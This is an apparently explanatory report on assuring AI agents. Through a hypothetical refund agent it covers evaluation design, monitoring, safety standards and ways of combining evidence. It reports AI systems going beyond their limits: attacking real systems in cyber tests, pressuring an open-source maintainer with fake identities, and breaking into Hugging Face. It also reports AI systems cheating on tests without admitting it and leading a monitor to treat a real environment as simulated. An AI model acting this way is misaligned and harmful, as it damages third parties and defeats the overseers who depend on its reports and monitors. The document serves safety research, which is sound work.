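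Anthropic first said that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it withdrew this explanation as too strong because it relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5's run from several points and edited the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation probably explains less of its behaviour than the first report suggested.

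Another model had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. The first report cautiously treated this as a possible sign that newer models behave better. But when the researchers restarted that run, the model usually carried on attacking, so the good outcome may have been luck.

The researchers also recreated the Mythos 5 incident in an environment that really was simulated. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved this way about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world, where the newer models might behave better.

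A tester should check the replica as carefully as the agent, because a "no internet access" line in the prompt is only declared evidence about the environment. An examiner can read the network settings, try to reach the outside world from inside the replica, and keep a separate record of all traffic during the test. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. *Securing AI testing environments* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) gives related advice for higher-risk cyber tests and warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

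A faulty environment can also make a test easier than intended. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. AISI had blocked internet access, but a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start. The result therefore supports a claim about attackers already inside such a network, but is much weaker evidence about attackers who still have to get in.

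Twelve successes in 12 runs put the success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. More runs would raise that figure but wouldn't correct the starting position. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from real companies, such as having no cloud services, real users or security staff who respond to an attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

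### AISI's tests with and without the internet

AISI has observed unsanctioned attacks both on the real internet and in full simulation. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity.

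In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

In September, AISI published tests run in a fully simulated environment, again with GPT-6 Astra's classifiers off. The tests measured how often models carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

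| | August report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Simulated networks plus the live internet | Fully simulated |
| What the figure counts | Runs with any unsanctioned action on the internet | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 runs (2.9%) | 6.3% of runs |
| Other models | Claude Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs (21%) | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%; GPT-5.5: 0% |
| Main reason for doubt | Few events, in runs that influenced each other | The model may have noticed the simulation |

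The figures in the row for GPT-5.6 Sol count different things, so they don't show that the model behaves about twice as badly in simulation. OpenAI describes Sol's two actions in August as the misuse of outside accounts and services. Neither was a completed supply-chain attack, so Sol would probably have scored zero in August under the September rule. One run in 35 is also compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 15%, even if the runs were independent.

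The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used, and Sol's run used an access token that another company's agent had left behind. The tasks also differed. In some of the August runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its permitted scope.

The August runs show that such behaviour can happen outside a simulation, which contradicts any claim that these models never act against real people under such conditions. But AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and it is unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

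The September tests are better for comparing models and finding causes, because AISI could repeat the situation safely and change one part of it. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. But Help Net Security reports that AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results, so the 29.2% figure does not predict how often this would happen in real use.

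The ranking of the models also depends on the test. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But AISI found Astra to be the worse of the two. Both results may be correct for the situations tested, so a buyer who sees only one could easily choose the wrong model.

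### One model, three results

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR counted cases where the model cheated by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
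|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Under the standard rule, the interval is 5 to 40 hours, so allowing for sampling error, the true value could plausibly be as high as about 3.5 times the estimate. Counting the cheating as success multiplies the estimate by at least 24. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle how to count the cheating.

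Discarding the disputed attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was probably not far ahead of others.

How to treat cheating on a test depends on the claim being tested. A model that finds the hidden answers hasn't shown programming skill, but if the claim is that an agent keeps to its rules, the cheating counts as a failure.

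The refund agent could produce a similar dispute. Suppose it handles 100 cases, settles 60 properly, leaves 15 unresolved, and satisfies the other 25 customers with store credit it had no permission to issue. Its success rate is 60% if the credits count as failures, 80% if the tester excludes those cases, and 85% if they count as successes. The sampling error on the 60% is only about 10 percentage points either way. The tester therefore has to choose the rule before seeing the results and should publish the number of disputed cases.

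The tester also has to detect the cheating. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counts any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to achieve the task's goal as cheating. METR's definition is somewhat different, so their rates aren't interchangeable either.

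### What monitoring in service misses

Once the refund agent is in service, the customers and money are real. But nobody has planted the forgeries or written an answer key, so the shop has to notice failures by itself.

The shop can't rely on the people affected to report its agent's failures. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations in its first report, and says that neither had noticed the intrusion. The shop's complaints will also undercount the failures that the refund limit is supposed to prevent, because a customer who gets £60 too little will probably complain, while one who gets £60 too much has little reason to.

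Searching the records afterwards can also miss failures. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access for Claude to review. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

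Finding all four known incidents is a useful but small check on the search. It shows only that the detection rate is above 47%, with 95% confidence, and even this assumes that the four are typical of all such incidents. Anthropic already knew about these four, and they may have been easier to find than any that remain.

A reviewer who looks only at outcomes will miss still more. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examined 456 benchmark runs of a customer-service agent for a phone company. The benchmark's score marked 231 as failures. A program that compared the agent's steps with the company's rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391, and two further checks brought it to 407. In one run that the benchmark scored as a success, the agent read that a phone line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway. Some flags may be false alarms,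 and Huang warns that the 49 unflagged runs are not evidence of compliance.

A checker that reads only the log cannot always tell whether the agent broke a rule, because a run that broke it can produce the same log as a run that did not. For example, the shop might also claim that its agent refunds only broken goods. An honest customer and a liar can send the same message and the same photograph of a broken kettle, so the shop would have to ask for some of the kettles back to check the claim.

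Automated reviewers can be misled too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. The monitors would have caught the other incidents in the test but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor for the refund agent could likewise accept the agent's explanation that the manager had approved a payment. Comparing the payment ledger with the approval log avoids this problem, because neither depends on the agent's explanation.

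Human correction can hide an agent's failures even when the records are complete. Suppose a shop's agent proposes the wrong amount in 5% of refunds, and employees correct nine out of ten of these before the money is sent. The ledger shows errors in only 0.5% of refunds. If the shop gets busier and employees catch only half of the wrong amounts, that rate rises to 2.5%, although the agent hasn't changed. Both rates measure the agent and the employees together. To learn the agent's own error rate, the shop has to record each proposal before anyone edits it and check a random sample of the proposals that employees approved unchanged.

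## Can safety integrity levels be applied to AI agents?

The shop could begin as the safety standards do, by working out what an unapproved refund might cost and deriving how dependable the limit has to be. This step is the same whether a clerk, a conventional program or a language model pays the refunds. But the work that IEC 61508 prescribes for that level, such as code reviews, module tests and restricted programming languages, suits software that people write. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing about how it handles refunds by reading its billions of numerical weights.

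Safety engineers disagree about what to do next. Some would extend the standards to cover AI. Others would leave the AI out of the safety function and make the claim about a guard instead. A third group would stop tying each level to fixed techniques and have developers argue for the safety of each system separately.

### Sorting AI by its role and by how well existing methods fit

In 2024, ISO and IEC published general guidance on functional safety and AI systems in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. India adopted the same text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Established functional-safety standards did not cover AI at the time, and some explicitly banned it. TR 5469 gives an example classification with two scales, one of which, the usage level, describes the role of the AI.

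| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions | A model decides whether an approval for £140 is valid |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but can't make its decisions | A model watches the guard for signs of malfunction |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that then makes decisions automatically | A coding agent writes the guard's decision rule |
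| B2 | Helps only with development, without automated decisions | A model suggests test cases for the guard |
| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The agent's behaviour determines how often the guard has to act |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and can't affect it | A model on a separate system writes product descriptions |

The other scale describes how far known methods apply. Class I technology can meet the existing safety standards. In Class II, the standards leave a gap that developers can close with additional design and testing methods. In Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. Parts of the same component can belong to different classes. The ordinary C++ code that runs a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

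At usage levels A1 to C, a Class III technology has no recognised route to compliance. At level D, the existing standards are enough for every class, because the AI can't interfere with the safety function. Level D is also the only one at which the AI may go on learning in service. (An agent that keeps notes between chats is an awkward case, because its weights stay fixed while its behaviour changes.)

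If the refund limit is only a sentence in the prompt, the language model is the safety function. That is level A1, and the model is probably Class III, so the shop cannot comply. If the payment system enforces the limit, the agent moves down to level C or D. The difference between the two matters, but it is not obvious which applies.

An example of level C in TR 5469 is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The refund agent does this. Suppose the guard wrongly lets through one forbidden request in 1,000. If the agent makes two forbidden requests a week, the shop will pay an unapproved refund about once in ten years. If a new forgery spreads among customers and the agent starts making 50 forbidden requests a day, the shop will pay about 18 unapproved refunds a year, even though the guard's error rate hasn't changed.

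To reach level D, the shop has to segregate the agent from the guard and control the agent's behaviour. A sandbox would stop the agent from editing the guard's code or the approval table, but not from sending more requests. The shop could add a rule to the guard that switches off the refund tool after three blocked requests in a day. However badly the agent behaved, it could then make only about 1,100 forbidden requests a year, and the guard would let through about one of them. The shop can limit the agent's influence this way without knowing anything about the model, though an attacker could trigger the rule to stop refunds for everyone else.

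### What the carmakers' document adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts two existing standards to AI in cars. It tailors ISO 26262 for AI that malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for AI that works as designed but not well enough. It leaves hazard analysis to the existing standards, so a carmaker would still assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) based on severity, exposure and controllability.

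According to ISO, AI has too many applications and is developing too fast for anyone to write detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Its document therefore focuses on principles for a project-specific assurance argument. An ASIL still shows the carmaker how serious the risk is, but it doesn't come with a fixed list of AI techniques.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the data used to train and test a model, from dataset requirements to maintenance. A shop that rents its language model could do little with this part because it never sees the training data. It could make more use of the guidance on operation, which covers periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument and renewed testing and approval after retraining. To follow that guidance, the shop would need a contract that requires its supplier to announce changes to the model.

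### A list of AI techniques for each SIL

A more literal extension would keep the lists of techniques. IEC 61508 has tables that match techniques to SILs for each step of software development, and a committee could write similar tables for the steps of developing an AI model. Such a table might recommend testing an agent with forged notes at SIL 1, then require this test at SIL 2 and also recommend training the model on forgeries. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes this option and rejects it. Adler and Klaes worked on ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI that focused on industrial machinery.

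TR 5469 partly addresses this question in an annex on applying the software part of IEC 61508 to AI technology. In 2022, Adler and Klaes thought the project was moving towards a rule-based approach.

With a table, a developer knows in advance what to do, and an auditor can check whether the developer did it. Adler and Klaes concede that a checklist takes less reasoning than an argument and can be faster and cheaper.

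Their main objection is that AI techniques should be as effective at a given SIL as traditional techniques are for ordinary software, but nobody can compare the two because the standards don't define a measure of effectiveness for software techniques. A committee writing a table of AI techniques would therefore have no target to match.

They add that AI can't achieve the required failure rates. A SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, whereas AI models generally get between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases wrong on common classification tasks, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. But those error rates fall within the bands for SIL 1 and SIL 2, so they rule out only the higher levels. Agent B, which broke the refund limit in 2% of its runs, would be in the SIL 1 band if each run counted as a demand. The evidence is also limited because the figures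 date from 2022, cover classifiers rather than agents, and count every misclassification, though not all are dangerous.

The more serious objection is that nobody has measured how effective the lists are at any level. Agent B's 2% came from a laboratory test. If B's developer had followed a SIL 1 list and nobody had run the test, the developer could not have told from the list whether the rate was 2% or 20%.

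### Letting a guard carry the claim

Bloomfield and Rushby would not assign the language model any level. In their account, engineers can make a system dependable by avoiding faults, by tolerating them, or by limiting the damage and recovering. Aircraft software relies mainly on avoiding faults. A trained model can't, because testing alone can't establish very low failure rates and engineers don't understand the model well enough to supply the remaining evidence.

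Tolerating faults is easier to justify because engineers have less to prove about a guard than about the model. To show that the refund agent never asks for a forbidden payment, an engineer would have to know how the model responds to every possible message. A guard only has to check the requests the agent makes. Engineers have long used a similar approach to protect critical systems from commercial software of uncertain quality. The guideline ASTM F3269-17 endorses this approach for unmanned aircraft.

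Bloomfield and Rushby expect serious failures to persist even as models improve, so guards would still be needed. In an example they borrow from Koopman, two systems each fail seriously once in a million demands. In the first, the failures come from 100 faults, each of which shows up once in 100 million demands. After a billion demands, the developers will have seen practically all of these faults and can fix them. In the second, the failures come from 100,000 faults, each of which shows up once in 100 billion demands. A billion demands will reveal only about 1% of them, and fixing those will leave the failure rate almost unchanged.

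If language models resemble the system with 100,000 faults, repairing each observed failure will barely help. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect they do, but have no measurements that establish it. They also accept that a guard may be unnecessary where failures do little harm, because statistically valid testing could provide enough confidence by itself. Typical AI benchmarks don't qualify as statistically valid testing.

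A guard also needs enough information about the world to recognise a violation. A drone that must stay inside a fixed area is easy to guard, because a conventional navigation system can track its position and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary. A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because the guard has to locate pedestrians and will probably need AI to do so. If the guard uses the same camera software as the car and that software misses a pedestrian, the guard will allow a fatal manoeuvre.

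The refund limit is like the drone's boundary, because the guard can get everything it needs from conventional databases. The shop could give this guard an integrity level and develop it with the techniques in IEC 61508, and the language model wouldn't need an integrity level. But if the shop also claims that its agent refunds only broken goods, the guard has to decide whether a photograph shows a broken kettle, which puts it in the same position as the guard in the car.

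The guard's position outside the model matters. Developers also build protections into the model itself, for example by training it to refuse certain requests. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this can help but see no way to assure the benefit, because the protection depends on the same understanding of the situation as the behaviour it is meant to check. A forged note that makes the agent treat £140 as approved by the manager will probably also stop it from refusing the request. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that as models improve, developers will rely on these internal protections and remove the external ones.

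Guards also have a drawback, because a simple guard can respond only crudely. A car's emergency system can slam on the brakes, but it can't choose a better route. The refund guard will block a legitimate £140 refund at midnight because no employee is awake to approve it, and by then the agent may have told the customer that the money is on its way. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to design the primary system and its guards together. In the shop, the agent should identify refunds that the guard will block and tell those customers to expect a delay.

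### Behaviour that nobody can specify

Many of the things a shop wants from its agent can't be written as a rule about amounts and approvals. For example, the shop may want the agent to give honest advice about whether a customer can still return a kettle after 40 days. To check that advice, a guard would need information about the shop's terms, the law, the order history and how the customer understood the answer. Conventional software can't get all of that from a conversation.

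Bloomfield and Rushby examined guards based on ethics and other general rules and found that they can provide only weak assurance, because someone or something must first interpret the situation. For example, a guard for a writing assistant may be unable to distinguish a foreign student improving an essay from a plagiarist disguising one.

The proposed answer is to use several layers. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that intervenes when the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system that stops the reactor if both fail. Only the shutdown system has to be dependable enough to support the safety claim. The other two make shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, rare. An AI system could have a similar structure, with a second AI checking the first and a conventional guard as a backup to both.

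The shop could have a second language model read each reply before the customer sees it. Suppose the agent gives wrong advice in 2% of chats, and the second model catches 90% of the errors that a tester plants. If it does as well in service, customers will get wrong advice in 0.2% of chats. But it may do worse, because both models may misread the same ambiguous sentence in the returns policy. If it catches only half of the agent's real errors, the rate will be 1%.

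Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming that two systems fail independently. If they did, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would together fail once in 100 million, but no feasible test can establish independence, and difficult cases tend to make both fail. Bloomfield and Rushby would use the second model to reduce the demands on a conventional guard and base the strong claim on the guard alone.

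However, it is hard to say what the conventional guard would be for honest advice. A reactor has a safe state and instruments that show when to enter it. The shop's nearest equivalent to a shutdown is passing the customer to an employee, but something still has to detect that the advice is wrong. The guard could check narrower facts, such as whether every amount and deadline in a reply matches the shop's records. It could also replace the agent's answers about legal rights with approved text. These measures would support a claim about amounts, deadlines and fixed answers, but the broad claim of honesty would still depend on the two language models.

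Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect guards to provide full protection in a complex environment, and they also recommend preparing to recover from failures. If a customer loses £60 because of bad advice, the shop can refund it. This makes a weakly supported claim more tolerable in a shop than in a hospital, where some mistakes are irreversible.

### A separate argument for each system

Adler and Klaes would replace the lists with an assurance case, in which the developer argues that the measures chosen for one system are sufficient. Besides the problem of effectiveness, they point out that a safety standard relies on an unwritten argument about why its techniques make a system safe. That argument assumes that safety functions are fairly simple, like an emergency stop. A mobile robot that dodges people has to predict where they will move, and its developers may never have thought of the cyclists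 in a particular yard. A developer can meet every requirement in the standard without anyone noticing that this assumption no longer holds.

They suggest that the developer should first show that conventional software could not reasonably replace the AI, and then that the design limits the consequences of AI failures as far as is practicable, for example with plausibility checks. Only after that should the developer argue about the model itself, with separate claims that its failure probability is as low as practicable and that this probability meets a target.

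The refund agent might not get past the first step. If a web form could collect the order number and the reason for the refund, the shop would have to explain why a language model should handle payments. It might answer that many customers describe their problems in ways a form can't capture. That is a good reason to let the model talk to customers, but not to let it decide whether a £140 refund needs approval. At the next step, the shop would presumably add the guard, and the claim about the limit would then depend mainly on conventional software.

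The argument therefore leads to much the same design that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, including an assurance case for the complete system. The last claim still requires a target failure probability, but without the assumption that a particular set of techniques will achieve it.

Two competent auditors may disagree about whether the argument in an assurance case is good enough. The experts in the ExamAI discussions raised this problem, and Adler and Klaes know of no objective criterion that settles it. An auditor also needs to understand both safety engineering and data science, and very few people do. Suppliers may also want to keep details secret. For example, the company that trained the refund agent's model could easily refuse to show the shop the evidence that the shop's argument depends on.

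Aviation had not settled on assurance cases either when Adler and Klaes wrote in 2022. A NASA report co-written by Rushby called them the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency did not explicitly mention them in its guidance on machine learning.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for a similar approach to AI training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which one of the most advanced models learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents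 in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is complex in new ways. Bloomfield and Rushby set a much higher standard. They want an argument that has no gaps and that no credible new information would overturn. They note that assurance for the most critical aircraft software typically costs more than developing the software.

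By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. During research, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring and cuts the training systems off from the internet. Once a model has wider access, its good behaviour and the controls around it become more important.

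OpenAI depends more on the model's behaviour when the model can do more outside the laboratory. This is hard to avoid, because a model with no outside access would be of little use to customers. Containment can also fail. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now has its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes, which directly tests the containment claim.

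The reviews are mainly first-party evidence. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Like an outside audit of the developer, the reviews don't cover the shop's refund tool.

### Two questions behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about whether techniques for AI have a known effect. Suppose training on forged notes reduces successful forgeries from 5% to 0.5% in one model. To put this technique in a SIL table, a committee would need reason to expect a similar reduction in other models and against future forgeries. One successful experiment isn't enough, particularly when attackers can look for forgeries the training missed.

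Supporters of a table could fairly reply that nobody has measured how well the techniques for ordinary software work either. But those techniques have some support besides their track record, and most techniques for AI don't yet. A reviewer who finds that the refund guard doesn't add up the payments on an order can see the fault, correct it and understand why the correction works. After training a language model on forgeries, the developer has only test results as evidence that the training worked.

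The answer also depends on whether something outside the model can limit the harm.

| | A guard can limit the harm | No guard can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| AI techniques have a known effect | Give the guard a SIL; the techniques reduce how often it has to act | A table of AI techniques for each SIL could work |
| AI techniques have an unknown effect | Give the guard a SIL and take no credit for the model | Argue the case for each system, and claim no more than the evidence supports |

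The £100 limit belongs in the left-hand column regardless of what anyone discovers about training. Honest advice belongs mostly in the right-hand column and, for now, in the bottom row.

A developer can sometimes move a hazard to the left by changing the system's job. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that runs on an isolated track, so it doesn't need sophisticated AI to recognise other traffic. Similarly, the shop could require customers to return a broken kettle before it pays them, so the guard would only have to check that the parcel had arrived.

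A guard can also limit the harm without recognising the bad behaviour. If it caps the agent's refunds at £500 a day, the shop can't lose more than that per day to fake photographs, even if every kettle was intact. The cap doesn't add support for the claim that the agent refunds only broken goods, but it lets the shop make a separate claim about its maximum loss, which conventional software can enforce. This works because the guard can add up the refunds. The shop can't cap the harm from bad advice in the same way, because the guard has no similar total to track.

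## How is evidence of different grades combined, and when does it lapse?

A shop may have a review of its payment guard's code, several hundred simulated chats and a month of live payments, but need one answer about the refund limit. It could use the grade of the weakest evidence, average the grades, or write an argument that explains how the evidence fits together.

### The weakest grade or the average?

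Suppose two refund agents have equally good safeguards but different evidence for them. A laboratory tested most of Agent C's safeguards in its own sandbox, but only a policy document supports the approval step. An examiner read the code behind every one of Agent D's safeguards. The table uses the evidence credits and severity weights from AgentStripes.

| Part of the claim | Weight | Agent C | Agent D |
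|---|---|---|---|
| The guard enforces the limit | 3 | Sandbox, 1.00 | Code, 0.70 |
| Approvals come from employees | 3 | Documentation, 0.50 | Code, 0.70 |
| Someone can trace each run | 2 | Sandbox, 1.00 | Code, 0.70 |
| Weighted average | | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Weakest credit | | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Agent C has the higher average credit, but Agent D's weakest credit is higher than Agent C's. The average is misleading here because the claim holds only if the guard works and the approvals are genuine. No amount of laboratory testing of the guard will show whether the agent can forge an approval. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues let the weakest of four parts set the headline level. Naik and colleagues cite an older precedent, the ML Test Score of 2017, which takes the lowest of four section scores so that a team can't neglect any section.

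The weakest-grade rule assigns too low a grade when evidence of different grades supports the same point. If the shop has 2,000 clean runs and adds a page of documentation about them, the documentation is weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the runs any weaker.

The rule also doesn't account for how many steps a claim depends on. Suppose tests put the failure probability of each of three steps below 1%, each with 95% confidence. Huang gives a general method for combining them, which is to add the limits and add the chances that the limits are wrong. The probability that at least one step fails is then below 3%, with at least 85% confidence, even if the steps aren't independent. The whole claim therefore has weaker support than any of its steps, which the weakest grade alone doesn't show.

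### An assurance case for the refund limit

Each piece of evidence in an assurance case has a stated purpose, so the evidence doesn't need a common scale. If the shop counts store credit as a refund, its claim about the £100 limit follows from four statements.

| Statement | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The guard blocks any payment that would take an order above £100 without a matching approval | Static: an examiner read the code. Simulated: split payments and approvals for the wrong order | Two requests at the same instant |
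| 2. The agent can't give customers money without going through the guard (**most doubt**) | Static: the agent's tools and credentials. Simulated: attempts to pay by other routes. Field: the accounts contain no refund that is missing from the guard's log | A tool or account that nobody listed |
| 3. Only an employee can create an approval | Static: the agent can't write to the approval table. Field: employees confirm a sample of their approvals | A stolen or shared login |
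| 4. The guard in service is the one that the examiner read | Static: matching file hashes. Field: a daily comparison | A change between two comparisons |

Statement 2 is the most doubtful because an examiner can read all of the guard's code but can't be sure that a list of payment routes is complete. Huang similarly makes guarantees of this kind conditional on every relevant call passing through the gate. The state that the gate checks must also still hold when the action happens. Two simultaneous £60 refunds would break that second condition.

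The case also helps the shop decide what to do next. Suppose its engineers put the chance that each statement is false at 1%, 6%, 2% and 1%. The chance that at least one is false is at most 10%. Another thousand chats with forged notes would hardly reduce that total, because they mostly test statement 1. Removing the agent's store-credit tool might cut the 6% to 2%. These percentages are judgements, and another engineer might choose different ones, but the two engineers would know which statement they disagree about.

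### What merged evidence established about a phone company's agent

In October 2026, Huang published a more formal way to combine evidence and tried it on the 456 customer-service runs, of which four checks had flagged 407. The method uses a ledger with an entry for each obligation, such as a company rule. Each entry records the system, the evidence required, and whether anyone has supplied it.

The merged evidence established very little. Of the 20 rules in Huang's ledger, seven applied in at least one run and were never broken, which shows only that the agent followed them in those 456 runs. The agent broke each of the other 13 at least once. One of these forbids restoring a phone line after the agent has seen that the contract has ended. It applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30.

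Huang then replayed the 30 forbidden calls against a gate, which rejected all of them. If the gate meets the conditions above, the prohibition holds in every run of an agent with this gate. But the gated agent is a different system from the one that produced the 456 runs, so the ledger doesn't transfer evidence between them. Nobody let the agent continue after a refusal, so there is no evidence on whether the gated agent follows the other 19 rules. The refund shop would have the same gap after adding its guard, because its old chats wouldn't show what the agent tells a customer whose refund the guard has blocked.

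The ledger also contains no limit on the probability that the agent breaks some rule in service. A low failure rate on the benchmark wouldn't supply one, because

P(violation) ≤ P(run fails the benchmark) + P(violation in a run that passes)

and nobody has measured the last term. Even for a single rule that the agent never broke, the limit depends on how one counts. The 456 runs were 114 tasks with four attempts each. Counting tasks gives an upper limit of 2.6%, while counting runs gives 0.66%, which Huang calls optimistic.

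The 49 runs that no check flagged are not evidence of compliance, because each check looks for one kind of failure and a run can fail in some other way. The number also depends on which checks the assessor uses. The other three checks alone would have flagged 312 runs and left 144 unflagged, but the rule checker finds violations in 95 of those 144. A fifth check might find more failures among the remaining 49.

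Following every written rule isn't enough either. In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them more data for $2. The agent had checked the customer's usage before the sale, as one of the 20 rules requires.

### When two sources count as one

One of the four checks in that trial was a monitor that raises an alarm during a run. It flagged 161 of the runs that failed the benchmark, when about 93 would be expected if its alarms were independent of the benchmark's verdicts. Huang had trained the monitor on those verdicts, so its agreement with them does not independently confirm them. It flagged none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a line against the rule. When Huang trained it on violations of that rule instead, it flagged 22 of the 30.

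Two checkers can also be built on the same misinterpretation of a rule. A second, separately written program agreed with the rule checker on all 9,120 verdicts, one for each rule in each run. This makes a programming error unlikely, but both programs used the same interpretation of the rules. If two programs for the refund shop both compare single payments with the £100 limit, they will pass two unapproved payments of £60, which total £120.

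Graders from the same model family may likewise make the same mistakes. Naik and colleagues treat agreement among such graders as evidence of consistency but not of correctness. Their highest evidence level requires any language model that responds during the test to come from a different provider than the agent's model. Suppose the refund agent accepts "the manager agreed to the full £140" as an approval. A grader built on the same model may accept it too, so its agreement wouldn't be independent confirmation. A grader from another company is less likely to share the mistake, though it still could.

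Brömme calls self-reporting, such as logs written by the agent, useful but insufficient, because the agent under examination is also the one reporting. If a second AI system audits the refunds by reading only the agent's log, the shop still has one source of evidence. The payment provider's ledger would be a second source.

### Why a second argument can lower confidence

Safety engineers sometimes support a claim with two separate arguments, called legs, such as one from testing and one from verifying the code. They hope that a flaw in one leg will not affect the other. In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) examined this with a mathematical model of an idealised safety system. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut doubt about the claim to a third of its previous level. In other cases,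 adding a second leg lowered confidence in the claim, even though that leg fully supported it. Littlewood and Wright took no position on how often this happens with real systems.

In an invented example, the claim is that the refund agent, without its guard, breaks the limit in fewer than 1% of runs. Before any tests, the engineers think there is an 80% chance that the agent breaks the limit in 0.1% of runs and a 20% chance that it does so in 2%. They also think there is a 5% chance that the grader is broken and misses every violation.

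| Evidence so far | Confidence in the claim | Chance that the grader is broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% |
| 300 clean runs | 98% | 8% |
| 2,700 more clean runs from a second team with the same grader | 89% | 57% |

Even the better agent would get through 3,000 runs without a violation only 5% of the time. The perfect record is therefore evidence that the grader is broken, in which case its verdicts tell us nothing about the agent. The second team could have prevented this by using a different grader or planting known violations to check that the first one works.

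### Which changes end a claim?

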